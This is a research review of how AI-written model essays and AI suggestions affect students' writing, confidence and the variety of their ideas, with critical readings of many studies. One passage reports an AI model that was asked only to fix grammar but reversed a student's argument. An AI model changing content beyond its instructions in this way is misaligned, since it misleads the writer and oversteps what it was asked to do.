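*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI-written essays rely more on statistics and logic than human essays do, and less on personal experience. Essays that involved AI also cited expert opinion, which the human essays rarely did, and AI editing tended to remove the first person. A language model sorted the arguments into types, so the categories may partly reflect that model's habits.

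These differences matter most in assignments that center on personal experience. Students who read an AI exemplar for a reflective essay might conclude that a good reflection reveals little about its writer.

The structure of whole essays is harder to measure, because grammatical counts don't capture the order of paragraphs. ChatGPT added a conventional essay plan to Nordmann's rubric without being asked, but this is only one example of what a model may add.

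Comparing AI essays with average student work also mixes style with quality. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing 980 AI essays, ten by each of 14 models on each of seven school topics, with 2,934 essays on those topics by American students in grades 6 to 12 that had all scored 5 or 6 out of 6. Nobody asked the models to write as students, so their essays show the default style. The Loughborough and AI for Education templates do specify a student's perspective, and may produce less formal writing.

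It is only partly clear how much of this persists in the models of 2026. The March and June papers on argument and density make it likely that the newest models still write dense and impersonal essays, but this isn't certain, because a paper published this year may analyse essays from older models. The evidence on repetition is better because Schaeffer and colleagues included models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model, in line with the original study. That figure averages old and new models, so a few of the newer ones could be more varied than the rest.

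### When two schools use different products

Suppose two teachers at different schools use AI for Education's sample prompt for a superior essay on symbolism in *The Great Gatsby*, one with ChatGPT and the other with Gemini. If the models behave as they did in these studies, both essays may well start with the green light at the end of Daisy's dock, treat it as a symbol of the American Dream, and use the same formal, impersonal style.

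The essays won't be identical, and using a different product makes them somewhat more varied. By Davey and colleagues' figures, switching models closes about half the gap in variety between two answers from one model and answers from two different people. Those figures include some very small models whose answers in several languages were incoherent, which makes different models look more varied than they are. The benefit may be smaller among the larger models that schools are likely to use.

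No study has yet collected the AI exemplars that schools hand out and measured how alike they are. Teachers are unlikely to notice any similarity, since each sees only one exemplar.

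## What learners take from a model answer

A model essay can affect a learner in three ways that are easy to confuse. Her next text may be better, which markers can check by scoring it without knowing what she has read. She may get better at telling a strong essay from a weak one, even when the weak one is hers. Her text may also become more like the model. A student who borrows a good opening sentence improves her text and makes it resemble the model, but she may still not know why the sentence is good.

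### What language learners notice

Second-language writing researchers were using model texts as feedback well before ChatGPT. Learners write a text, then list how it differs from a model text on the same topic. They then rewrite their own text without looking at the model, and in some studies they write on a new topic a week or more later. Nobody corrects their mistakes. Writing first gives learners something to compare with the model, as Nicol's theory requires, and those who couldn't find a word while writing are likely to look for it there.

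*Using model texts as a type of feedback in EFL writing* (2023) provides a baseline without AI. In the study, 60 second-year students at a Chinese university wrote a short essay in English on the importance of social responsibility. A control group of 20 only wrote and rewrote their essays. The other 40 also compared theirs with two model texts from institutions that publish model essays for a national English exam.

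Those 40 students recorded 310 differences, almost eight each, and 72% of them concerned vocabulary. One student, for example, had written "company" where the model had "enterprise". Many picked out "imperative", "pillar" and "ascribe" as advanced words they could not have come up with themselves. Vocabulary had also made up 61% of the problems all 60 students reported while writing their first drafts, so the readers were partly looking for words they had just struggled to find.

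Some differences between a student's essay and the model were not faults in the essay. "Enterprise" is no better than "company" in most sentences, and another student noted that their essay had a title and the model did not. Several students had been unsure how many paragraphs an argumentative essay should have. Both models had three, and the paper counts this among the problems that students solved by reading them, although most argumentative writing has no fixed number of paragraphs.

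Two raters scored the essays on vocabulary, grammar, content and organisation. The students who had read the models outscored the control group on the rewrite, and again a week later on a different topic. The rewrite scores are weak evidence of learning, because students often took their arguments straight from the models. The later essay is a better test, though students could still reuse the models' phrases and sentence patterns. The control group received nothing in place of the models, so the result shows only that models are better than no feedback.

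Half of the readers used a worksheet to classify each difference and explain why they approved or disapproved of the model's version. One of its sample answers was that the student's own expression was better. This group noticed more than the other readers and wrote the best essays on both occasions. The worksheet did several things at once, so nobody can tell whether inviting readers to disagree helped.

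A model answer can also be pitched at the wrong level, though a chatbot can adapt a text in seconds. *Using model texts as a type of feedback in EFL writing* describes an earlier study in which 17 Spanish secondary pupils did not find adequate solutions to their problems in the model texts, most likely because nobody had adapted the texts to their level.

### When a chatbot writes the model

A quasi-experiment compared three groups of Chinese high school students, 104 in total. One group received no feedback on their English writing, another received a model text written by teachers, and the third received one written by ChatGPT. The groups wrote about equally well at the start. Afterwards, both groups with a model text did much better on content, organisation, vocabulary and grammar than the group without feedback, and they improved by similar amounts.

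This is useful evidence because it separates the effect of having a model answer from the effect of who wrote it. But similar improvement doesn't prove that the two kinds of model answer work equally well. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 35 students. A simple comparison of final scores would then reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign individual students to groups at random.

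The students generally liked ChatGPT's model answers, but worried that the style might be unnatural and the content might not fit their own context. Marks for grammar and organisation wouldn't show whether the students had picked up that style.

In *Exploring the use of GenAI in model texts as a feedback instrument* (Lu and Zeng, 2025), 12 university students generated their own model texts with Kimi, a Chinese chatbot. They used only two prompts on average but included several specifications in them. Like the learners in the earlier study, they noticed mainly vocabulary, along with content, and they carried a relatively high share of what they noticed into their revisions. They appreciated being able to tailor the text but found it hard to evaluate critically and to decide how much of it they could ethically reuse.

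With 12 students, the study can't show that generating a model answer improves writing. It does show what learners can control when they write the prompts. They can ask for simpler words or more examples, but they can't easily ask for a quality they haven't yet learned to recognise.

*AI as a Teaching Assistant* (Olędzka, Benesio Carace and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which students aged 16 to 18 used AI to generate model answers for exam tasks. About 30 students took part at each participating school in Poland, New Zealand and Vietnam. In a survey, they praised the clarity and structure of the answers and saw them as practical templates for later use. On an advertising task, however, the analysis found that the answers lacked a central creative idea and specific business goals. The paper reports higher scores when students retook tests, but it describes no comparison group and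 closely analyses the work of only two students.

A template with strong structure and weak ideas could still raise an exam mark, but it would be a poor guide to what makes an advertising campaign good.

### Learning from an AI-written cover letter

The strongest evidence that people learn from AI examples comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). In its final experiment, 2,003 people spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. For the practice stage, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group rewrote a second letter alone, another rewrote it with an AI writing tool, and the third only read an AI-rewritten version, which was not labelled as such. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter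 without AI, with copying and pasting blocked.

People who only read the AI letter scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who practised alone. If scores followed a bell curve, about 64% of the readers would have beaten the average person in the solo group. The readers did as well as those who practised with the AI tool, although they spent less time and typed nothing. When Lira and colleagues retested 633 people a day later, the readers' advantage over solo practice was still 0.32 standard deviations.

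OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the letters and may have favored writing like its own. Scores from Anthropic's Claude showed a larger advantage, 0.49. Stronger evidence comes from people who compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. They had a modest preference for the readers' letters, which won 52% of their comparisons on average, against 47% for letters from the solo group.

Solo practice was an easy baseline to beat. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 2,238 people, those who practised alone wrote barely better letters than those who did not practise. A few minutes of rewriting apparently teaches very little, with or without the one suggestion for improvement that participants received afterwards.

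A third experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. Some participants revised a letter with the tool, and others revised it after an editor had commented on it and rewritten it. On a later letter written without help, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher, but the people choosing whom to interview preferred the two groups' letters equally often. The AI's own rewrites had easily beaten the editors' rewrites in similar comparisons, so it is a little surprising that learners who saw the AI's rewrites did not go on to write letters that human readers liked better.

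None of the experiments compared an AI letter with a human letter of the same quality, so they do not show that AI authorship adds anything. They do support using good examples, and they show that AI can supply them cheaply.

The scores for the five principles show what the readers learned. In the table, the first column of figures shows how much higher the AI letter scored than the letters people wrote alone during practice. The second shows how much higher the readers scored than the solo group on the final test. Both use a scale from 0 to 10, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

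| Principle | AI letter's lead in practice | Readers' lead on the test | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use enough formatting, but no more | 5.41 | 1.21 | 22% |
| Make navigation easy | 2.75 | 0.59 | 21% |
| Less is more | 2.90 | 0.27 | 9% |
| Make responding easy | 2.71 | 0.23 | 8% |
| Make reading easy | 1.77 | 0.07 | 4% |

The shares are rough because the practice and test letters were different, but people took far more from the example's layout than from its sentences. The scoring instructions mention bold type and highlighting for formatting, and headings and the grouping of related ideas for navigation. These features are visible at a glance. Short words and simple sentences are harder to notice, and the readers gained almost nothing on easy reading. The solo group already scored 7.0 out of 10 on that measure, so the readers had less to gain, but they also closed a smaller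 share of the gap.

Language learners noticed words, while these adults picked up layout. The two findings may still be consistent if each group took what it lacked and could easily point to on the page. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments differed in almost every other way.

Everyone in these experiments had studied the principles before seeing an example, much as Sadler recommended using descriptions and examples together. A student who asks a chatbot for a cover letter without any lesson may learn less, or may learn to use bold type without learning the principle that warns against overusing it. Lira and colleagues also doubt that the result extends to mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show the steps behind it. Each person saw only one example, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who consults AI examples every week.

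### Standards that look out of reach

A very good example may also put people off. Todd Rogers, a co-author of the cover-letter experiments, had earlier found this with human work. In *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, Rogers and Feller (2016) studied 5,740 students in a large online course who had to assess at least three classmates' essays. The course assigned the essays at random, so some students received unusually good ones.

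About 68% of students who assessed essays of average quality earned a certificate, compared with 45% of the 100 students who assessed the best sets of essays. With so few students in the second group, its true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%, which is still well below 68%. The effect was concentrated among students who assessed the best essays. Over the whole range of essay quality, an increase of one standard deviation lowered the chance of earning a certificate by only about one percentage point, and reading poor essays did not help anyone.

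Rogers and Feller then ran an online experiment with 361 people. Each wrote a short essay and assessed two others, either both excellent or both poor. The researchers had written these essays but presented them as the work of peers. Afterwards, 43% of those who had read the poor essays chose to write another essay for a possible bonus, compared with 27% of those who had read the excellent ones. Readers of the excellent essays felt less able to match what they had read, rating their ability at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, against 6.5 for readers of the poor ones. They also saw the ability to write such essays as less important to who they were.

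No group read average essays, so some of the difference may have come from the poor essays encouraging people. Rogers and Feller think this is less likely, because poor essays had no such benefit in the online course.

Both studies concern human peers, which matters because Rogers and Feller argue that readers take the excellent essays as typical of their classmates' work and conclude that they themselves are falling behind. A student who knows that a chatbot wrote an essay has no reason to think it typical of her classmates, but she might think so if someone had saved the same essay as "sample essay, top band".

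The closest test of the AI label suggests that it can raise confidence. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) studied how people see their own creative ability after encountering AI work. In one experiment, which Waikar describes for Northwestern University's Kellogg School, people read a caption and then wrote their own funny captions. Those who believed AI had written the first caption were more confident than those who believed a person had, but independent raters found the two groups' captions equally funny.

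Reich and Teeny say the effect occurs because people regard AI as a lower standard of comparison in creative work. The effect weakened in fact-based domains, where people consider AI their equal or better, so a physics pupil may get no such lift from an answer labelled as AI-generated. The lift may also shrink for creative work as more people come to think AI writes well.

Lira and colleagues found no sign of discouragement either, even though their example was far better than most participants' own letters. It scored an average of 7.8 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for the letters people wrote alone during practice. Participants who read the example rated their own writing skill about as highly as the other groups did and were about as likely to ask for feedback. But they were in a short paid study, with no course to drop out of, and had no reason to think another participant had written the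 example.

Results are less encouraging for people who write with AI. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that people's confidence in their writing ability fell during a session with a language model, while their trust in the model rose. The paper suggests that they may have been comparing themselves with its consistently good output. Those whose confidence fell had relied heavily on asking the model to edit, while those whose confidence recovered had more often asked it to review. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people's confidence in using creativity to solve problems fell from 4.10 to 3.67 after an AI-assisted creative task, with no significant change in a control group. These people had handed over part of the work, which could lower confidence for reasons unrelated to how good the output looked.

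Skilled writers can respond to AI-generated exemplars by changing their idea of what writing is for. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who learned that some of the prose they had been judging came from AI further trained on high-quality books. One had never thought a machine capable of style and found the discovery scary and frustrating. Several came to value writing less for its surface and more for the process and human experience behind it. Their view somewhat resembles that of the online essay writers who decided that the skill revealed little about them, though it may also be a considered view that they had never needed to state before.

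### Whether judgement improves

Writing a better letter does not necessarily make a learner a better judge of letters. The readers in the cover-letter experiment improved more than the people who practised alone, but did not report having learned more. They had no false sense of mastery, but they hadn't noticed their progress either. Researchers could test judgement directly by having them rank unfamiliar letters and comparing their rankings with those of experienced recruiters.

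Confidence is a poor measure of how well students judge their own work. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) found that students who received AI comments on their work were more confident about it than a group in which most students saw no comments. The paper warns that more confident students may not be judging their work more accurately. To find out, researchers would have to compare students' own assessments with independent marks. The groups also came from different cohorts, which may have differed in confidence from the start.

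People can also draw confidence from a success that doesn't reflect their own skill at the task. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a conceptual paper, considers a student who has AI write an email and gets a warm, prompt reply. She learns that the system writes good emails and gets better at using it to produce them, but she doesn't get better at writing them herself. The argument applies less to someone who studies an AI email and then writes her own, because she has at least tried the task.

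Limited evidence suggests that students judge the structure of a text better than its ideas. *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence* (Eaton, Harris and Vearncombe, 2025) examined how undergraduates evaluated writing produced with and without AI. The students could usually assess the structure but struggled to assess the ideas. AI did not create this difficulty, since they had it with human texts too.

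AI models may still make the difficulty more harmful. A student who can judge structure but not ideas will mistake an orderly essay with a weak argument for a good one, and chatbots produce orderly essays very reliably. Unlike a graded script from last year, a chatbot's essay may reach her before anyone has checked its argument.

### Better, or only more alike

Improvement and imitation are especially hard to separate when the same rubric rewards both. Suppose a model essay has three paragraphs and uses the word "imperative", and a student's next essay does the same. A marker who values clear organisation and advanced vocabulary will give the student a higher mark, but the mark doesn't show whether the student now understands organisation or has remembered one arrangement that works.

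The cover-letter scores are open to the same doubt, because Lira and colleagues measured how well each letter followed the five principles but not how closely it resembled the example. People may have used more headings and bold type because they understood the lesson on formatting, or because they remembered what the AI letter looked like. The advantage lasted a day and carried over to a new letter, which rules out simple copying of content, but a remembered layout would carry over too.

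Researchers could test whether students copy features that good work does not require by using two model answers that markers had judged equally good but that differed in structure and style. Half of a class would read answer A and the other half answer B, and everyone would later write on a new topic without help. If readers of A wrote three paragraphs and readers of B wrote five, as their model answers had, and both groups earned the same marks, then the students would have copied a feature that good work did not require.

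## How seeing an AI example changes what people produce next

No one seems to have published a version of that experiment with AI exemplars. The closest tests use a much smaller task than an essay, the Alternate Uses Test, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as flying a pair of pants as a flag. It takes a couple of minutes and has no right answer. Software can score thousands of ideas for originality, and its scores agree fairly well with human ratings.

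### Ideas, strategies and a test without AI

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, gave this task to 460 people in the US and UK. They randomly assigned people to three groups for the first three objects. One group worked without AI. Another saw seven uses that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for each object. The third saw seven strategies from GPT-4o for finding uses, based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist whose letters stand for moves such as substituting, combining and eliminating parts. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without AI.

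On the new object, people who had seen AI ideas did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone in how original, numerous or varied their ideas were. People who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than the solo group, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another.

That last result concerns variety within one person's list. Someone whose uses for a bottle all involve cutting it in half has a less varied list, but that list may still differ from everyone else's. To test whether people's ideas converged, Kumar and colleagues drew ideas at random from each group and measured how varied the samples were. On the final object, ideas from the strategy group were again more alike. But while people could still see the AI's help, the three groups had been about equally varied by this measure, which is odd if the strategies were making people's ideas more alike.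 The strategy group also didn't differ significantly from the group that saw ideas, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that strategies have more effect than ideas.

The lists of ideas had so little lasting effect partly because people made limited use of them even while they could see them. People submitted about two fewer ideas per object than they had been shown, and their ideas scored nearly half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than the AI's. The listed ideas were also hard to reuse for other objects. A good use for a tire is rarely a good use for a bottle, whereas a general strategy like "combine it with something else" works for any object.

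This may hold a lesson for teachers, who tend to worry that sample essays will make students' work alike and worry less about rubrics. Students can reuse a rubric, as they can a strategy. For example, they can apply the conventional essay plan that ChatGPT added to Nordmann's rubric to every essay they write. They can also reuse the structure of a sample essay on phone bans for the next question, though not its arguments. If the result carries over to essays, the reusable parts of an exemplar should have the most lasting influence. That would fit the cover-letter experiment, in which people took much more from the AI letter's layout than from its sentences.

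One reason for caution is that SCAMPER tells people how to produce ideas, while a rubric tells them how to judge work, although students often read rubrics as instructions. The strategies also took more effort to read and apply, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that mental load or fatigue may explain the weaker results. Finally, no group got the same checklist from a book, so the experiment can't show whether AI authorship mattered.

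The second experiment, with 640 people, used word puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (it is "book"). People who had received hints from GPT-4o later solved fewer puzzles alone than people who had received no help, by about 11 percentage points. People who had received the answers did not differ significantly from the solo group. Convergence means little when there is only one right answer, but guidance again affected later work more than finished answers did. The hints were also longer than the answers, so mental load could again be the reason.

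### A month later

These experiments tested people only minutes after they had seen the AI's output. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 university students for much longer. On the first day, all of them worked alone, thinking of alternative uses for an object and solving a product-design problem. For the next five days, about half could use ChatGPT 4.0 for similar tasks. On day 7 everyone worked alone again, and about a month later they listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey.

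The table shows the average similarity of the ideas within each group on the alternative-uses task.

| When | Group without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, one group using ChatGPT | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| About a month later, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students produced better ideas than the other group while they had ChatGPT, but that advantage disappeared on day 7. Their ideas were still somewhat more alike, and the later survey answers also shared more identical strings of characters.

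This is the only result here that suggests convergence lasting for weeks, and the evidence for it is weak. The gap was twice as large after a month as on day 7, whereas an effect of past use would normally fade. Each day had a different object, and even among students who never used ChatGPT the average similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so a gap of 0.06 on one object is not strong evidence. Some of the paper's results are also inconsistent. According to the text, the groups' ideas were equally novel after a month, but one table gives a significant difference. And if students filled in the survey at home, a few may have used ChatGPT.

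Even if the effect is real, working with ChatGPT for five days differs from reading an exemplar. These students may have learned a way of searching for ideas, which would resemble the strategies in Kumar and colleagues' experiment more than the list of ideas.

### Copying what is on the screen

Design researchers studied fixation long before image generators existed. In classic experiments by Jansson and Smith, designers who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as those who did not, but their designs were more like the example. People often don't notice that they are borrowing from an example. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people did so even after being told not to.

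Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues tested whether AI images help people break away from an example (*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, 2024). Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot. They all first saw an example robot drawn by the researchers, with 14 features such as arms and legs. A third then worked without further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney V4, the standard version in May 2023.

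Two raters counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. The estimated share was about 24% for people with no outside images, 33% for those using Google and 35% for those using Midjourney. Midjourney users therefore copied more than people with no images, but Google users copied nearly as much. The evidence that Midjourney users also produced fewer and less varied sketches is weaker, and the fall in originality was small.

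The participants' prompts help explain the result. Many participants reused words from the written brief, such as "kind" and "caring", or asked for a robot, and 44% of the images Midjourney returned were humanoid robots much like the one they had already seen. When the images shared more features with the researchers' robot, the participant's next sketch tended to share more of them too. One participant admitted to copying the images and then tweaking them.

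Some people avoided copying the robot but copied something else instead. One typed "goddess", got pictures of women, and drew several versions of a woman's face. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this shift fixation displacement. The feature count registers no fixation in these sketches because they have little in common with the robot. A student who asks a chatbot for a new example because last year's essay seems limiting could likewise end up copying the new one, and a teacher who compared her work only with last year's essay wouldn't notice.

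Participants could consult Midjourney throughout the task, so the study doesn't show what they would have drawn from memory. Other design research has reported different results. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, describes the experimental results on AI and fixation as contradictory. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites experiments by Hou and colleagues in which generative AI improved designers' creative performance and seemed to reduce their fixation.

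### When AI ideas made people's work more varied

The largest of these experiments found that people's ideas diverged. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, recruited 844 volunteers, many of them through a newsletter for creative professionals. They gave 3,414 answers to the task Kumar and colleagues used. For each object, the volunteers ranked a set of example ideas by creativity, then submitted one of their own.

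The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed from one person to the next in chains of 20. In the control condition, each person saw the six most recent human ideas (the first few people in a chain saw ideas from an older dataset). In the other conditions, some examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time. The researchers varied whether people saw few or many AI ideas and whether those ideas were labelled as AI.

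Seeing AI ideas made no difference to how creative people's own ideas were. But when people saw many AI ideas, the ideas they submitted differed more from one another. The effect was modest. When the researchers repeatedly compared pairs of samples, the sample from a high-exposure condition was more varied roughly 65% of the time, where no effect would give 50%. Labelling the ideas as AI-generated made little difference at high exposure. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect when they were unlabelled and no detectable effect when they were labelled.

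The chains suggest how this happened. In the control condition, people's ideas became more alike as a chain went on. The typical distance between ideas fell by about 0.4 points with each step, or about 7 points over a whole chain, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (unrelated). When the set included many AI ideas, the distance rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people were converging on each other's ideas, and that ideas from outside the chain partly reset this convergence.

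### How far the results really conflict

| Study | What people saw or used | Comparison group | Ideas produced without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | AI ideas for other objects | No examples | No significant change in variety |
| Kumar and colleagues | AI strategies | No examples | Less varied |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT, for five days | Five days of working alone | Slightly more alike after a month |
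| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Many AI ideas and some human ones, for the same object | Human ideas for the same object | More varied |

Whose ideas the researchers compared helps explain why the three studies disagree. Kumar and colleagues' clearest result is about variety within one person's list, which Ashkinaze and colleagues couldn't measure because each person submitted only one idea per object. The task and the software don't explain the disagreement, since all three studies used the Alternate Uses Test, two of them with the same five objects, and measured similarity with the same family of embeddings.

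Another possible explanation is that people in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw AI ideas mixed with human ones. If the human ideas kept people's work varied, replacing more of them with AI ideas should have reduced variety, but it increased it. That experiment never used sets of only AI ideas. Kumar and colleagues did, drawing each person's seven ideas at random from a pool of 20, and found no significant loss of variety either. So mixing doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least when different people see different AI ideas.

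The studies' different comparison groups explain more of the difference in results. In two of the studies, people who saw no AI output saw no examples at all. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, they saw other people's ideas and converged on those. AI ideas can therefore reduce variety compared with working alone but increase it compared with reading other participants' recent ideas. Fresh human ideas from outside the chain might have worked as well as the AI's, but no condition tested this.

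Another possible explanation, from Ashkinaze and colleagues, is that their participants came across AI ideas passively, as people do when they read online, whereas people in many other studies worked with a model. This fits the table, in which the students who became more alike had used ChatGPT for days, but one small study of active use isn't enough to confirm it.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. None of these experiments found that seeing a varied list of AI ideas made people's later unaided work more alike. The signs of convergence are weak, and they appeared when people were given reusable strategies or used AI for days. The experiments could have missed a small effect of the lists, because Kumar and colleagues planned their first experiment to have only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate one.

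Pupils who all read the same AI essay differ from the people in all of these experiments in three ways: they have one example rather than a changing set, it answers a question very like their own, and somebody has told them it is good. Each difference seems likely to increase copying. Older research on design contests may be a better guide. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), designers who can see the leading entries produce work that is better on average, but much less original, than the work of those who can't. People made those leading entries, so a shared exemplar can have this effect whether or not AI produced it.

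### Writing with AI suggestions

Other experiments study the texts that people write with AI's help, rather than their later unaided work.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. In each country, randomly selected writers received suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words each, which they could accept by pressing a key.

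The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike. The reported statistics overstate the certainty of the rise in similarity because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts. Part of the rise also comes from GPT-4o's wording, which made up about half of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

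Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with GPT-4o's suggestions in one country with unaided texts from the other. The suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, but brought American writing only 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both shifts are small, but the larger one is in the direction one would expect, since GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

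The choice of topics changed only modestly. None of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose sushi, compared with three of the 36 who had suggestions. The share who chose Christmas hardly changed, and the share who wrote about an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%. The groups are too small for these differences to prove much.

The clearer change is in how people described the same things. One person writing unaided about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks but left out the worship and focused on family gatherings, gifts, and happiness and warmth. One unaided writer described cooking biryani, a rice dish, with nutmeg in the style of Malabar, a region in south-west India, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, another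 writer praised its "rich flavors and spices", a phrase that could describe many other dishes. These examples illustrate the change but can't measure it, because different people wrote them.

The leave emails are a better test of style because they don't mention festivals or food that would reveal the writer's country. A simple program trained to predict the country was right for 83% of the unaided emails but only 60% of those written with AI suggestions. Always choosing India would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

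A teacher in Delhi who asks a chatbot for a model answer about a festival can name Diwali in the prompt to avoid getting an essay about Christmas. She is less likely to notice that the Diwali essay is generic, because nothing in it is wrong.

### Consulting a model or letting it write

Many experiments on convergence allow little back-and-forth between writer and model. According to *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), this may exaggerate the effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that researchers have also rarely varied the stage at which the human contributes.

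*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a trial in which researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and let them decide how to use it. Of these, 28 were light users, who mostly wrote the essay themselves. Some of the light users asked the model for information or advice, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

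On a map that places essays with similar content close together, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area where no unaided essay fell. The light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones. Heavy users were also about 69% more likely than unaided writers to stay neutral on the question. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs.

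The trial can't quite establish that consulting a model is safe but letting it write is not, because it randomised access to the model but not how heavily people used it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might both rely heavily on the model and write a neutral essay. The map also reduces many dimensions to two, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

A second test in the same paper avoids the problem of self-selection. It used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's claude-haiku. The students' revisions changed the content a little, in many different directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and all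 three moved the essays in much the same direction.

The shift persisted when the instruction was only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When claude-haiku edited the grammar, it reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, and deleted the "perhaps".

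An AI-corrected version of a student's own draft can also work as an exemplar. If she believes the AI has only fixed her mistakes, she may take every change as a correction, including changes to her argument.

### Which parts of an essay become alike

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) examined which features of essays converge when AI rewrites them. They took 1,375 existing student essays on two topics and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three different prompts. One prompt asked only for improvements. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. The third let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. No student used AI in this study, so none could reject a change.

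GPT-5 then scored every essay on five structural features and on overall quality. Quality rose a great deal with all three prompts. The table shows how the variance of the structural scores (how widely they spread) changed between the original and rewritten essays.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
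| Departure from standard essay plans | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The largest drop in the spread of scores, which was for logical links, may be the least worrying. With the simplest prompt, the third of essays with the weakest logical links rose from an average of 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, while the strongest third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. Most teachers would be pleased if their weakest writers caught up like this. Two essays can both score 4 for logical links and still connect their paragraphs quite differently, so a narrower spread of scores doesn't prove that the essays are more alike.

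The change in essay plans is more concerning. With the same prompt, the average score of the 34 essays that had departed furthest from a standard plan fell from 2.9 to 2.1, while that of the most conventional essays rose from 1.0 to 1.7. Part of this may be because extreme scores usually move towards the average when essays are scored again, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model tended towards one plan.

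Inoshita and colleagues put the most emphasis on the result for depth of argument, where specific instructions widened the spread of scores. They conclude that convergence depends on how people use AI and isn't inherent to it. The table does show that the prompt matters. But the essays GPT-5-mini wrote from scratch varied in depth almost as much as those it rewrote under specific instructions, so the extra variety may come from the model and not from differences between the students. The specific prompt also asked for counterarguments in every essay, which itself makes essays more alike.

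### Results with newer models

The tests without AI help used ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and GPT-4o. Nobody seems to have repeated them, the design study, or the comparison of Indian and American writers with the models of 2026. The evidence on AI editing is more recent and covers three companies' models, but stronger ones have replaced those too. It is hard to guess how better models would change the unaided results. People passed over many of GPT-4o's ideas even though they were more original than their own, but they might borrow more from a model they trusted more.

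## How marking rewards work that resembles AI writing

Marking can turn an AI exemplar into a standard. A student who reads the exemplar can ignore it, but she has less reason to if essays like it earn higher marks. Her classmates then also have a reason to write that way, even if they never saw the exemplar.

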